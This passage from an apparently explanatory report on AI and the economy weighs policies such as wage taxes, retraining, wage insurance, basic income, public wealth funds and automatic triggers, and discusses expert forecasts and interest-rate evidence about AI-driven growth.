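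Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how much less people work when the tax takes more of their pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output at today's labour share of 60 percent, 37 percent if the labour share is 45 percent, and 5 percent if it is 5 percent. Very high taxes on wages could therefore still pay for a great deal in 2030, but not in an economy where machines do almost everything.

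### Helping people find other work

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) matches US policies to three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and anything above the historical peaks. Fortune (2026) reported that the rate was 4.3 percent when the framework was published in June. Unemployment is a risky trigger for these policies, however. In the flexible-wage version of the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' pay collapses but overall unemployment is only 3.1 percent, below Anthropic's lowest level. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income.

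Retraining is among the measures Anthropic recommends at the lowest level. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarises an analysis of 56 randomised US studies by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff. Offering someone a place costs about 13,000 dollars and, on average, raises their chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about 1,000 dollars a year. The government recovers more than half of the cost through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly break even overall. A few programmes that train people for particular employers in a growing industry do several times better, but attempts to copy them have often failed.

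These gains are small next to what displaced workers lose. A worker who goes from a 60,000-dollar job to one that pays 15 percent less loses 9,000 dollars a year, nine times what the average programme adds. The studies also describe people who retrained a few at a time. If millions retrained at once, they would compete for the same vacancies, and AI might be able to do the new work before they had learned it. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

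Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job. If it covered half, the worker in the example would get 4,500 dollars a year for a limited time, which would make it easier to accept the job and stop searching. Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, by comparing workers just on either side of an eligibility cutoff. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that the insurance shortened unemployment by almost four months on average, raised total earnings by more than 18,000 dollars and paid for itself.

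Anthropic supports wage insurance but notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance also helps only people who find work, and in the extreme scenario, little more than a third of those who leave cognitive jobs have another job by 2030.

Unemployment insurance covers people who are still looking for work. Anthropic wants it to last longer automatically whenever unemployment is high, and cites evidence that longer benefits after 2008 and during the pandemic did little to discourage job searching. The practical obstacle is that many US states run the system on old software and took months to introduce emergency benefits in the pandemic. If displacement lasted for years, it would become hard to justify paying a former lawyer higher benefits than a former clerk, so Anthropic suggests moving long-term benefits towards the same amount for everyone.

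Under a job guarantee, the state employs anyone who wants to work. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that comes close to this. If AI caused mass unemployment, a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text companies use to measure AI use, would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. A job guarantee works best where there is a shortage of workers, as in elder care. If the state had to invent work that a machine could do for less, most people would be better off receiving the same money without having to work.

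### Universal basic income

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. Its big practical advantage is that nobody has to prove AI took their job. Firms have so far cut employment in AI-exposed occupations mainly by hiring fewer young people, and someone who never got a first job has no lost wage to insure and often can't claim unemployment benefits.

The disadvantage is the cost. US GDP per person is about 85,000 dollars, and would be about 112,000 with the extreme scenario's gain. Nine percent of the larger figure would give every American about 10,000 dollars a year. But cognitive workers are about a third of the population, so they would get only about a third of the money. Covering their average loss would take a payment of about 30,000 dollars a year to every American, or more than a quarter of GDP. Wealthy recipients would return much of their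 payments in tax, but tax rates would have to be far higher than for a payment to displaced workers alone.

A common objection to a basic income is that people would work less. This matters more when their work is worth more. In the extreme scenario for 2030, electricians and construction workers are scarce and their pay is a third higher than without AI, so a basic income that led many of them to stop working would lose a lot of valuable work. In Restrepo's much later economy, output would hardly change if everyone stopped working. A basic income therefore suits that economy better than the 2030 scenario, in which support for displaced workers would achieve more per dollar.

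Governments have begun to discuss basic income in connection with AI. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that South Korea's prime minister has proposed linking a basic income to a tax on AI wealth.

### Owning a share of the machines

People who live on payments from the state depend on whoever controls the state. Universal basic capital would give them assets of their own, so that they receive part of capital income as owners. Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* lists Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels among the supporters of this idea. Anthropic proposes extending the investment accounts that the US government already opens for newborns to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. Under its proposal, the government could fund the accounts partly with shares in AI companies.

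Small accounts take a long time to matter. At a return of 6.5 percent, 5,000 dollars grows to about 6,900 after five years and 62,000 after forty. Replacing a wage of 40,000 dollars would take about 615,000 dollars of capital. Anthropic accepts that the accounts cannot make up for job losses that come soon, and gives this as a reason to start them before the losses are visible. People who lost their jobs might also have to sell their shares to pay the rent.

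A public wealth fund owns assets on everyone's behalf, so nobody can sell their part in an emergency. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one through a single large tax, which the biggest AI companies would pay by handing over half their stock (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund would be worth an estimated 7 trillion dollars and pay an annual dividend of 5 percent. That is 350 billion dollars, or about 1,000 dollars for each American. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that harmed the public. The money would also support housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

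A dividend of 1,000 dollars is about a tenth of what compensation would cost per person in the extreme scenario. But the shares would probably be worth much more in that scenario than today. Korinek and Lockwood see this as the main attraction of public ownership, because it works like insurance. The fund earns little if AI disappoints and few people need help, and more if AI takes over people's work and tax revenue from wages falls.

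How well the fund insures people depends on which shares it holds. Developers of past technologies kept little of the value they created, so most of the gains from AI could go to the firms that use it, or to the owners of land and power stations. A fund that held shares across the whole economy would cover those cases too.

Taking half of a company's stock could also discourage future investment. Even though the tax would fall on wealth that already exists, investors who had seen it would expect another and might build their next company elsewhere. Governments could avoid this by buying shares with ordinary tax revenue, though they would get far fewer. A state that owned half of every AI company would also profit from the companies' growth, which could make it slower to stop a dangerous model.

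Some companies might share their profits voluntarily. In a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of any exceptionally large future profits. Making the promise costs little, but others would need a way to enforce it once the sums were enormous.

### Which taxes could replace the tax on wages

Korinek and Lockwood work out how taxation should change if machines become able to do essentially all valuable work.

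| Tax on | Today | Machines replace workers, and people consume the output | AI absorbs most of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Main source | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Consumption | Supporting | Main source | Irrelevant |
| Returns on capital | Supporting | Supporting | Main source |

Owners of machines pay a consumption tax when they spend their money, whatever its source. The tax does not penalise saving. Suppose someone has 100 dollars and can earn 5 percent a year. If a 25 percent tax is added to all prices, the money buys a fifth less, both now and in 30 years. A 40 percent tax on returns does not change what the money buys today, but cuts what it buys in 30 years by 44 percent. Under a tax on returns, people would save less and firms would build fewer machines, which could hold wages down.

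A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, because they spend all of their income and rich people do not. Paying the revenue out equally can more than offset this. For example, if one household has 20 to spend and another has 180, a tax of one fifth raises 40, and returning 20 to each leaves them with 36 and 164. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a consumption tax reduces income inequality when it pays for a basic income, but increases it when the government spends the revenue on capital investment or subsidies for AI.

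Evasion and administration limit how high the rate can go. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all current US tax revenue this way would take a rate of 37.5 percent, before any new support for displaced workers. People could avoid part of a high tax by doing more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. If the rate reached its practical limit and wealth were very unequal, some tax on returns to capital would be worth the lost investment.

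Economic rents are a better target for taxation than ordinary returns. A rent is what an investment earns beyond the return needed to make it happen. If a company would have built a data centre for a return of 8 percent and earns 20, taxing the extra 12 points would not have stopped the project. Land, radio frequencies and monopoly power all produce rents. However, rent is hard to tell from luck. A 20 percent return on one AI company may only offset investors' losses on several others that failed, and investors who expected the extra 12 points to be taxed away might not have backed any of them.

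A consumption tax fails if a few owners, or AI systems acting for them, reinvest nearly everything. The state would then have to tax the capital itself and decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If AI capital grew from 100 to 120 over a year, the tax would take 4.8. In one example where people care more about smoothing their consumption over time, the best rate is about 11 percent. The model assumes that owners cannot move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel consider such movement one of the biggest obstacles to taxing capital.

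The same reasoning applies to proposals for taxing AI directly. A tax on chips is a tax on capital and raises the price of everything firms produce with them, whereas a tax on the tokens households buy is a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend exempting business use from token taxes as long as people consume most of the output. With that exemption, the tax would not slow the replacement of workers, because the employers replacing them would not pay it.

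*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's objection that a token tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive and require the government to monitor people's use of AI. Charging the tax where the customer lives would cover foreign services too, but not models that people download and run themselves.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced another bill in September, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would set up a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes it as a way to make the companies that benefit most from AI invest in workers. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that taxes on technology companies would pay for the fund.

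Company profits may be too small at first to pay for such promises. In Jackson and Kanik's model, when a single company controls AI, its profits initially grow more slowly than the losses of the translators and programmers who compete with AI, so the government also has to tax the engineers who build AI, whose wages are rising. Later, a tax on profits is enough.

The tax rate on engineers also depends on how much support the government promises translators. If AI production is competitive and the government aims to keep translators' incomes at their old level, the rate first rises, then falls as the economy grows and the support takes up a smaller share of it. If translators are to share equally in the growth, the rate has to keep rising because the gap between their wages and the engineers' keeps widening.

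The United States has no national value-added tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the modern income tax and the value-added tax were both responses to major economic shifts, and that such responses have sometimes come late. This favours introducing a consumption tax at a low rate now, since raising the rate of an existing tax is much quicker than creating one during a crisis.

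### Slowing automation or steering it

Governments could also reduce the need for support by slowing displacement. Economists usually object that this sacrifices output that could have paid for compensation. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing displacement can be efficient when displaced workers need time to move to new jobs and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. This holds even for a government that does not care about inequality.

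A bookkeeper who loses her job to automation might need two years of training before she earns a good salary again. If she can't borrow enough to spread the loss over the rest of her career, she has to cut back on food and rent now, when each dollar matters most to her. A firm deciding when to automate compares its costs today with its savings later and ignores the timing of her losses. Firms therefore automate too fast, and a temporary tax on automation can make people better off overall.

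Good unemployment benefits would weaken this argument, because they serve the same purpose as the loan. The argument also holds only if workers have new jobs to move to. If AI were about to automate those jobs too, a delay would give people time to save but would not help them find lasting work. Anthropic says it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent, provided the rules applied to every firm. For milder disruption, it suggests tax credits for companies that move staff into substantially different roles, but warns that such credits can attract fraud and keep unproductive firms in business.

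Governments could steer AI towards tools that make workers more valuable, rather than slow it down. Existing taxes often encourage firms to replace workers instead. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone. Suppose a worker costs 90,000 dollars a year, including 30,000 in tax, and a lightly taxed machine does the same job for 80,000. The firm saves 10,000 dollars by switching, but the state loses 30,000. The economy also uses up 80,000 dollars' worth of equipment to replace someone who would have done the work for 60,000 after tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo have argued that the US tax code encourages too much automation in this way. Taxing labour and equipment more equally would remove the incentive, but higher taxes on equipment would also discourage machines that are worth having.

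In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson argues that developers should build AI that does things people cannot do, instead of imitating what people already do, because workers keep their bargaining power only as long as employers need them. Korinek and Stiglitz show in a formal model that when redistribution is costly, taxing technology that replaces labour can be worth some lost output because it encourages firms to invest in technology that raises wages.

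Steering technology to complement labour is unlikely to work for long. Companies use the same general models to assist workers and to replace them, so a tool that helps a lawyer today may replace the lawyer once the model improves. Korinek and Stiglitz themselves find that steering stops working once labour has lost most of its value. Governments could then still encourage innovation that makes food, housing and other things people buy cheaper, so that a given income goes further.

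### What people get from work besides pay

Work also gives people a routine, company and a sense of being useful. In an essay summarised by Project Liberty, the economist Betsey Stevenson argues that if AI displaces work, the challenge will be to preserve meaning, purpose, trust and social cohesion as well as incomes. Anthropic writes that "there is dignity in work", but acknowledges that not everyone shares this value judgement.

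Korinek and Juelfs ask when the government should pay people to keep working. Suppose someone's work produces 5 dollars an hour, but they would give up 8 dollars an hour to avoid it. If their income did not depend on working, they would stop, and the benefit to them, worth 8 dollars an hour, would exceed the 5 dollars of lost output. Enjoying the work does not by itself justify a subsidy, because people already take that enjoyment into account when deciding whether to work.

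A subsidy makes sense if the work has benefits that the worker ignores. If the same job also held a neighbourhood together, and this was worth 6 dollars an hour to others, its total value would be 11 dollars an hour, and it would be better for the person to keep working. People may also underestimate how much they would miss the structure of a working day. Korinek and Juelfs find that, without such effects, payments should not depend on work. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, Korinek and Juelfs conclude that society should phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and have little attachment to their jobs beyond the pay.

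Nobody has measured the hidden benefits of work well enough to set a subsidy. The unhappiness of unemployed people today is an uncertain guide to them, because unemployed people are poorer than their neighbours and live in a society that expects them to work. Pensioners often live well without jobs, but most had a career first and have friends who are also retired. If work turns out to matter a lot for its own sake, paid jobs in care and teaching would be a better use of public money than jobs created only to keep people busy.

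### Countries that own little AI

Most of these policies assume that the winners and losers live under the same government. Suppose a poor country has an income of 100 and earns 10 of it by running call centres for foreign companies. If the companies switch to AI, the country loses that 10, and the profits go to shareholders abroad. The country could tax its own use of AI, but if its people and firms spent 2 on foreign AI services, a 20 percent tax would raise only 0.4. A higher consumption tax would mostly fall on people who had just become poorer.

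Korinek and Stiglitz, as summarised by Karger and colleagues, warn that AI could concentrate profits in the richest economies and weaken the means by which poorer countries grew quickly in the twentieth century. Many of these countries also have no way to pay people who lose their jobs. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52 percent of the world's population has any form of social protection. Digital identity and payment systems would help, and would be useful even if AI had modest effects, but the payments themselves would still need funding.

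A country with savings could buy shares in foreign AI companies through a wealth fund, but the countries most at risk have the least to invest. Countries without savings would need transfers from abroad. According to Project Liberty's summary of the same essay collection, Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust proposes a "global dividend" that would share the gains from AI across borders.

If the 350 billion dollars a year from Sanders's fund went to all 8 billion people instead of only to Americans, each would receive about 44 dollars. That would be a noticeable rise for someone who lives on 1,000 dollars a year. But American voters would give up almost all of their 1,000-dollar dividend, and no international body can make them do it.

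## Planning when experts disagree

A transfer of 9 percent of GDP to displaced workers would be essential in the extreme scenario for 2030 and pointless in the modest one. Governments have to decide which policies to prepare before they know which scenario is more accurate, and their expert advisers disagree.

### What five groups of forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work on AI in industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants first judged how capable AI would be by the end of 2030.

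In the slow-progress scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or even days. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how much firms use AI.

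On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. They see a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress, yet their median growth forecast is close to recent growth rates.

| Economists' median forecasts | Recent value | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
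| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even in the last column, the figures for growth and wealth concentration have precedents. Growth averaged 4.1 percent between 1951 and 1973, and wealth was this concentrated in the late 1930s. An ageing population explains part of the fall in labour force participation. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million workers, to AI.

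If AI progresses rapidly, the AI experts expect a richer economy than the economists do, with faster growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2050. But they also expect a labour share of 40 percent and a median household income of 95,000 dollars, which is lower than the income the economists forecast.

The medians don't show the wide range of possible outcomes. Taken together, the economists' answers imply a 14 percent chance that labour force participation would fall below 45 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Rapid progress itself has a 14 percent chance, so the chance of both is about 2 percent. At today's population, such a fall would mean more than 45 million fewer people in the labour force.

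### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Tom Cunningham, now a researcher at METR, argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Acemoglu largely agrees with Trammell and Korinek about how automation affects growth, but they make very different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. If Cunningham is right, economists' forecasts should converge once everyone can see how capable AI has become.

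Karger and colleagues find that economists' growth forecasts depend less on how likely they think rapid AI progress is than on how much they expect it to raise growth. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Assuming rapid progress raises their median growth forecast for the late 2020s by about one percentage point, to 3.3 percent. The 13-point gap in probability therefore changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. When all the economists assume rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a range of 1.6 points.

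Karger and colleagues measured this by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The table shows the result for the economists' forecasts for 2030.

| Share of total variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| About growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| About which level of AI progress will occur | 4.9% | 0.3% |

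By this measure, economists disagree roughly fifty times as much about the effects of capable AI as about its arrival. The largest number in the table is individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

A weakness of the method is that Karger and colleagues had to treat slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so any disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about economics. This cannot explain much, because the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart. Even if half of the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, that would account for only about a quarter of the 16.1 percent.

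A bigger problem is that "rapid progress" covers such a wide range of AI capabilities. One participant might picture AI that barely meets the description while another pictures AI far beyond it, and their different growth forecasts would again look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because participants' written explanations described broadly similar AI. They also acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry. Cunningham could therefore be right about why economists disagree with the heads of AI companies, even if economists disagree with each other mainly about economics. In that case, more capable AI would settle economists' dispute with the company heads but not their disagreements with each other.

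### Which policies they support

About 72 percent of the economists support retraining for displaced workers, and 62 percent support more generous unemployment insurance. Fewer support a basic income of 1,000 dollars a month funded by a 15 percent value-added tax (37 percent) or a job guarantee (14 percent). The public also favours retraining, but is more supportive than the economists of the basic income (48 percent) and the job guarantee (57 percent).

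The two groups forecast similar growth and participation, so different expectations about AI do not explain this split. Economists who opposed the basic income worried that people would work less and that the tax would hold back the economy.

Karger and colleagues asked about support for policies without specifying how fast AI would progress, so the answers may reflect the fairly calm future that most economists expect. Retraining is a reasonable choice for that future, though past programmes have raised earnings by only about 1,000 dollars a year on average. Several economists doubted that such policies could keep up with rapid progress.

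### A survey that asked about the ingredients

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

The median respondent expects AI to do six of the eight tasks as well as a professional by 2030. The median respondent also expects people to use AI for 40 percent of what it could do, and a displaced worker to spend about eight months looking for a job. Opinions vary widely. For example, 39 percent of respondents expect AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent say it never will.

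Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through their model. The median result is growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030, close to the substantial scenario. This corresponds to an average of roughly 3.6 percent a year over the second half of the decade. Members of the public said 2.4 percent when Karger and colleagues asked them directly about growth in the same period.

People may accept that AI will be capable and widely used without working out what this implies for growth. But the model could also exaggerate AI's effects, and the two surveys used different samples at different times. Only 3,259 respondents answered all five questions, and people with firm views about AI may expect more from it. Korinek and colleagues took the inputs they hadn't asked about from the substantial scenario, which makes a result similar to that scenario's more likely.

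### Are the economists calm for good reasons?

The economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The arithmetic of weak links partly supports the economists' forecast of 3.5 percent annual growth. Replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 to 50 percent. Spread over the twenty years from 2030 to 2050, that gain would add 0.9 to 2 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from 2 percent to between 2.9 and 4 percent. The forecast is in the middle of that range.

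However, this calculation leaves out physical work, and if progress is rapid, robots could help in any home or factory. Twenty years is also a long time for firms to go without using machines that are as cheap and reliable as their staff. To defend 3.5 percent, economists need to identify bottlenecks that would remain even with good robots, such as regulation, scarce land or customers' preference for human service.

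The survey may have held the forecasts down. Participants saw charts of past values as they answered, and Karger and colleagues accept that this could have anchored them. Another expert panel, in February 2026, thought rapid AI progress more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a considered belief that AI's capabilities matter little for growth. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing the charts to only half of the participants.

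Professional forecasters' predictions have tended to follow the recent past. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* examines a long-running US survey of them. Those surveyed from 1992 to 1998 expected productivity to grow 1.5 percent a year over the next decade, but it grew 2.1 to 2.7 percent. By 2004 forecasters had raised their prediction to 2.5 percent, just as growth was about to fall to 1.3 percent.

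The forecasts were too low before the boom and too high after it. Poor data caused part of the first error, as statisticians initially put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.8 percent and later revised it to 2.7 percent. This record is a better reason to plan for a wide range of outcomes than to raise the central forecast.

### Interest rates as a test

Financial markets offer another kind of forecast, because investors lose money when they are wrong. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. The real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, then has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. The standard formula is

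*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *γ* at 1, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent gives a rate of 16 percent.

Expecting a catastrophe would also raise interest rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Long-term real rates were low in 2023, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent as evidence against AGI within 20 years.

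The test depends on whether expected growth raises interest rates, and earlier studies had cast doubt on this. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so they did not have to estimate how much inflation investors expected. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But these bonds have existed for only a few decades, and none of these countries has ever sustained growth near 15 percent.

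Long-term rates have risen only a little since 2023. Kishor calculates from professional forecasts of bond yields and inflation that the expected long-run real rate rose from about 1 percent to 1.7 percent by early 2026, which is far below 16 percent.

However, the test cannot detect a small probability of very fast growth. Suppose that investors expect growth of 2 percent for ten years. For the following twenty years they expect either 15 percent or more of the same. With the values of *ρ* and *γ* above, the 30-year real rate would be:

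| Chance of 15 percent growth after year ten | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A bond's payment is worth most to people who turn out not to be rich, so its price depends mainly on the possibility of ordinary growth. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but investors could still give it a 10 percent chance or more.

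Interest rates may not move in the predicted direction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors seem to take AI progress seriously, but according to the formula, they responded as if it meant slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome.

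Inequality could explain this. The formula assumes that everyone shares equally in growth. If the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, everyone else may expect to consume less and buy safe bonds, which lowers their yield. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Yet *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete for wealth because it will determine their share of AI's labour, and finds that this competition raises interest rates even before the technology arrives. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, so a fall in rates after the release of a new AI model does not show that investors expect AI to disappoint.

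### What economists would have to find out

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list nine "grand challenges" for research: economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (how states use economic strength against each other), information flows, safety risks, human well-being and transition dynamics. Transition dynamics were not on the earlier list that Korinek described for NBER. They are especially important for planning, because a government cannot use a theory of the economy after full automation to estimate how many people will need help in 2029.

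The most urgent gap is in basic measurement. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35 percent of US work hours in 2024. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI took part in 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. The later figure is lower because it counts each performance of a task separately, while the earlier one counts every hour in which AI helped with anything.

A regular survey could ask workers which tasks they did the day before, how often they used AI, and whether the AI did the task alone. By mid-2028, AI's share of all work differs by at least 2.7 percentage points between any two of the three scenarios. A random sample of 5,000 workers would have a margin of error under one percentage point, small enough to tell the scenarios apart if people answered accurately.

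Measuring displacement requires following people over time, including those who stop looking for work. Statistical offices could link records of pay and hiring to each employer's use of AI, as researchers have done in Denmark. The offices would then see how long displaced workers search, how much they earn in their next job and whether young people are finding first jobs.

Economists also need models in which the Kaldor facts can stop holding. A model that assumes a labour share of 60 percent and long-run growth of 2 percent will produce those figures whatever data about AI it is given. The model of Korinek and colleagues lets both change but does not link growth to the return that savers demand. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15.4 percent while capital earns 8.3 percent, about half the return that the interest-rate formula would require if growth stayed that high. Korinek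 and colleagues expect that adding the link could raise the return substantially. If savers demanded a higher return, firms would build fewer machines, and wages would be lower than in the published results.

### Measures that start automatically

When economists released the statement *We Must Act Now* in July, Korinek warned that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports. But acting early is hard to justify to someone who expects growth of 2.5 percent. One solution is to pass a law now that takes effect only if named indicators cross set levels. People who expect little from AI can support such a law because they expect it to cost almost nothing. The United States already does this on a small scale with extra weeks of unemployment benefits, which start automatically in states where unemployment is high and rising.

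Suppose that Congress approves wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits in advance. They start if either of two conditions holds for two quarters in a row:

- unemployment among cognitive workers is above 6 percent, about twice its normal level
- pay in cognitive occupations has fallen by more than 10 percent relative to pay in other occupations since mid-2026

These levels are illustrative. The table applies them to the results of Korinek and colleagues for the start of 2030.

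| Scenario | Cognitive unemployment | Change in relative pay | Do the measures start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.9% | −1% | No |
| Substantial | 4.5% | −6% | No |
| Extreme | 17.9% | −34% | Yes |
| Extreme, flexible wages | 2.6% | −66% | Yes, because of pay |
| Extreme, very rigid wages | 24.0% | −15% | Yes |

An unemployment trigger alone would miss the flexible-wage case. Average pay can also mislead because it rises if firms dismiss their lowest-paid staff first, so statisticians should compare the same people's pay over time. Neither indicator would capture young people who give up looking for a first job, so a third condition could cover the hiring of workers under 25.

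An ordinary recession could also trigger the measures. This would do little harm, because people who lose their jobs need help whatever the cause. But a tax on automation should start only if there is also evidence that AI is causing the job losses, such as a rise in the share of all work done by AI. Firms that expected the tax would have a reason to automate before it began.

Collecting and publishing two quarters of data could take about nine months. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work would rise by about eight percentage points in the nine months after mid-2028. Lower thresholds would bring help sooner but cause more false alarms. Payments that started small and grew as the indicators worsened would make the exact threshold less important.

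The measures could be harder to switch off than to switch on. Unemployment usually falls after a recession, but if AI permanently reduced the value of cognitive work, relative pay might never recover. Temporary support would then become permanent without a vote. If the measures expired after two years, Congress would decide whether to renew them, and by then it would have much better evidence of AI's effect on the economy.
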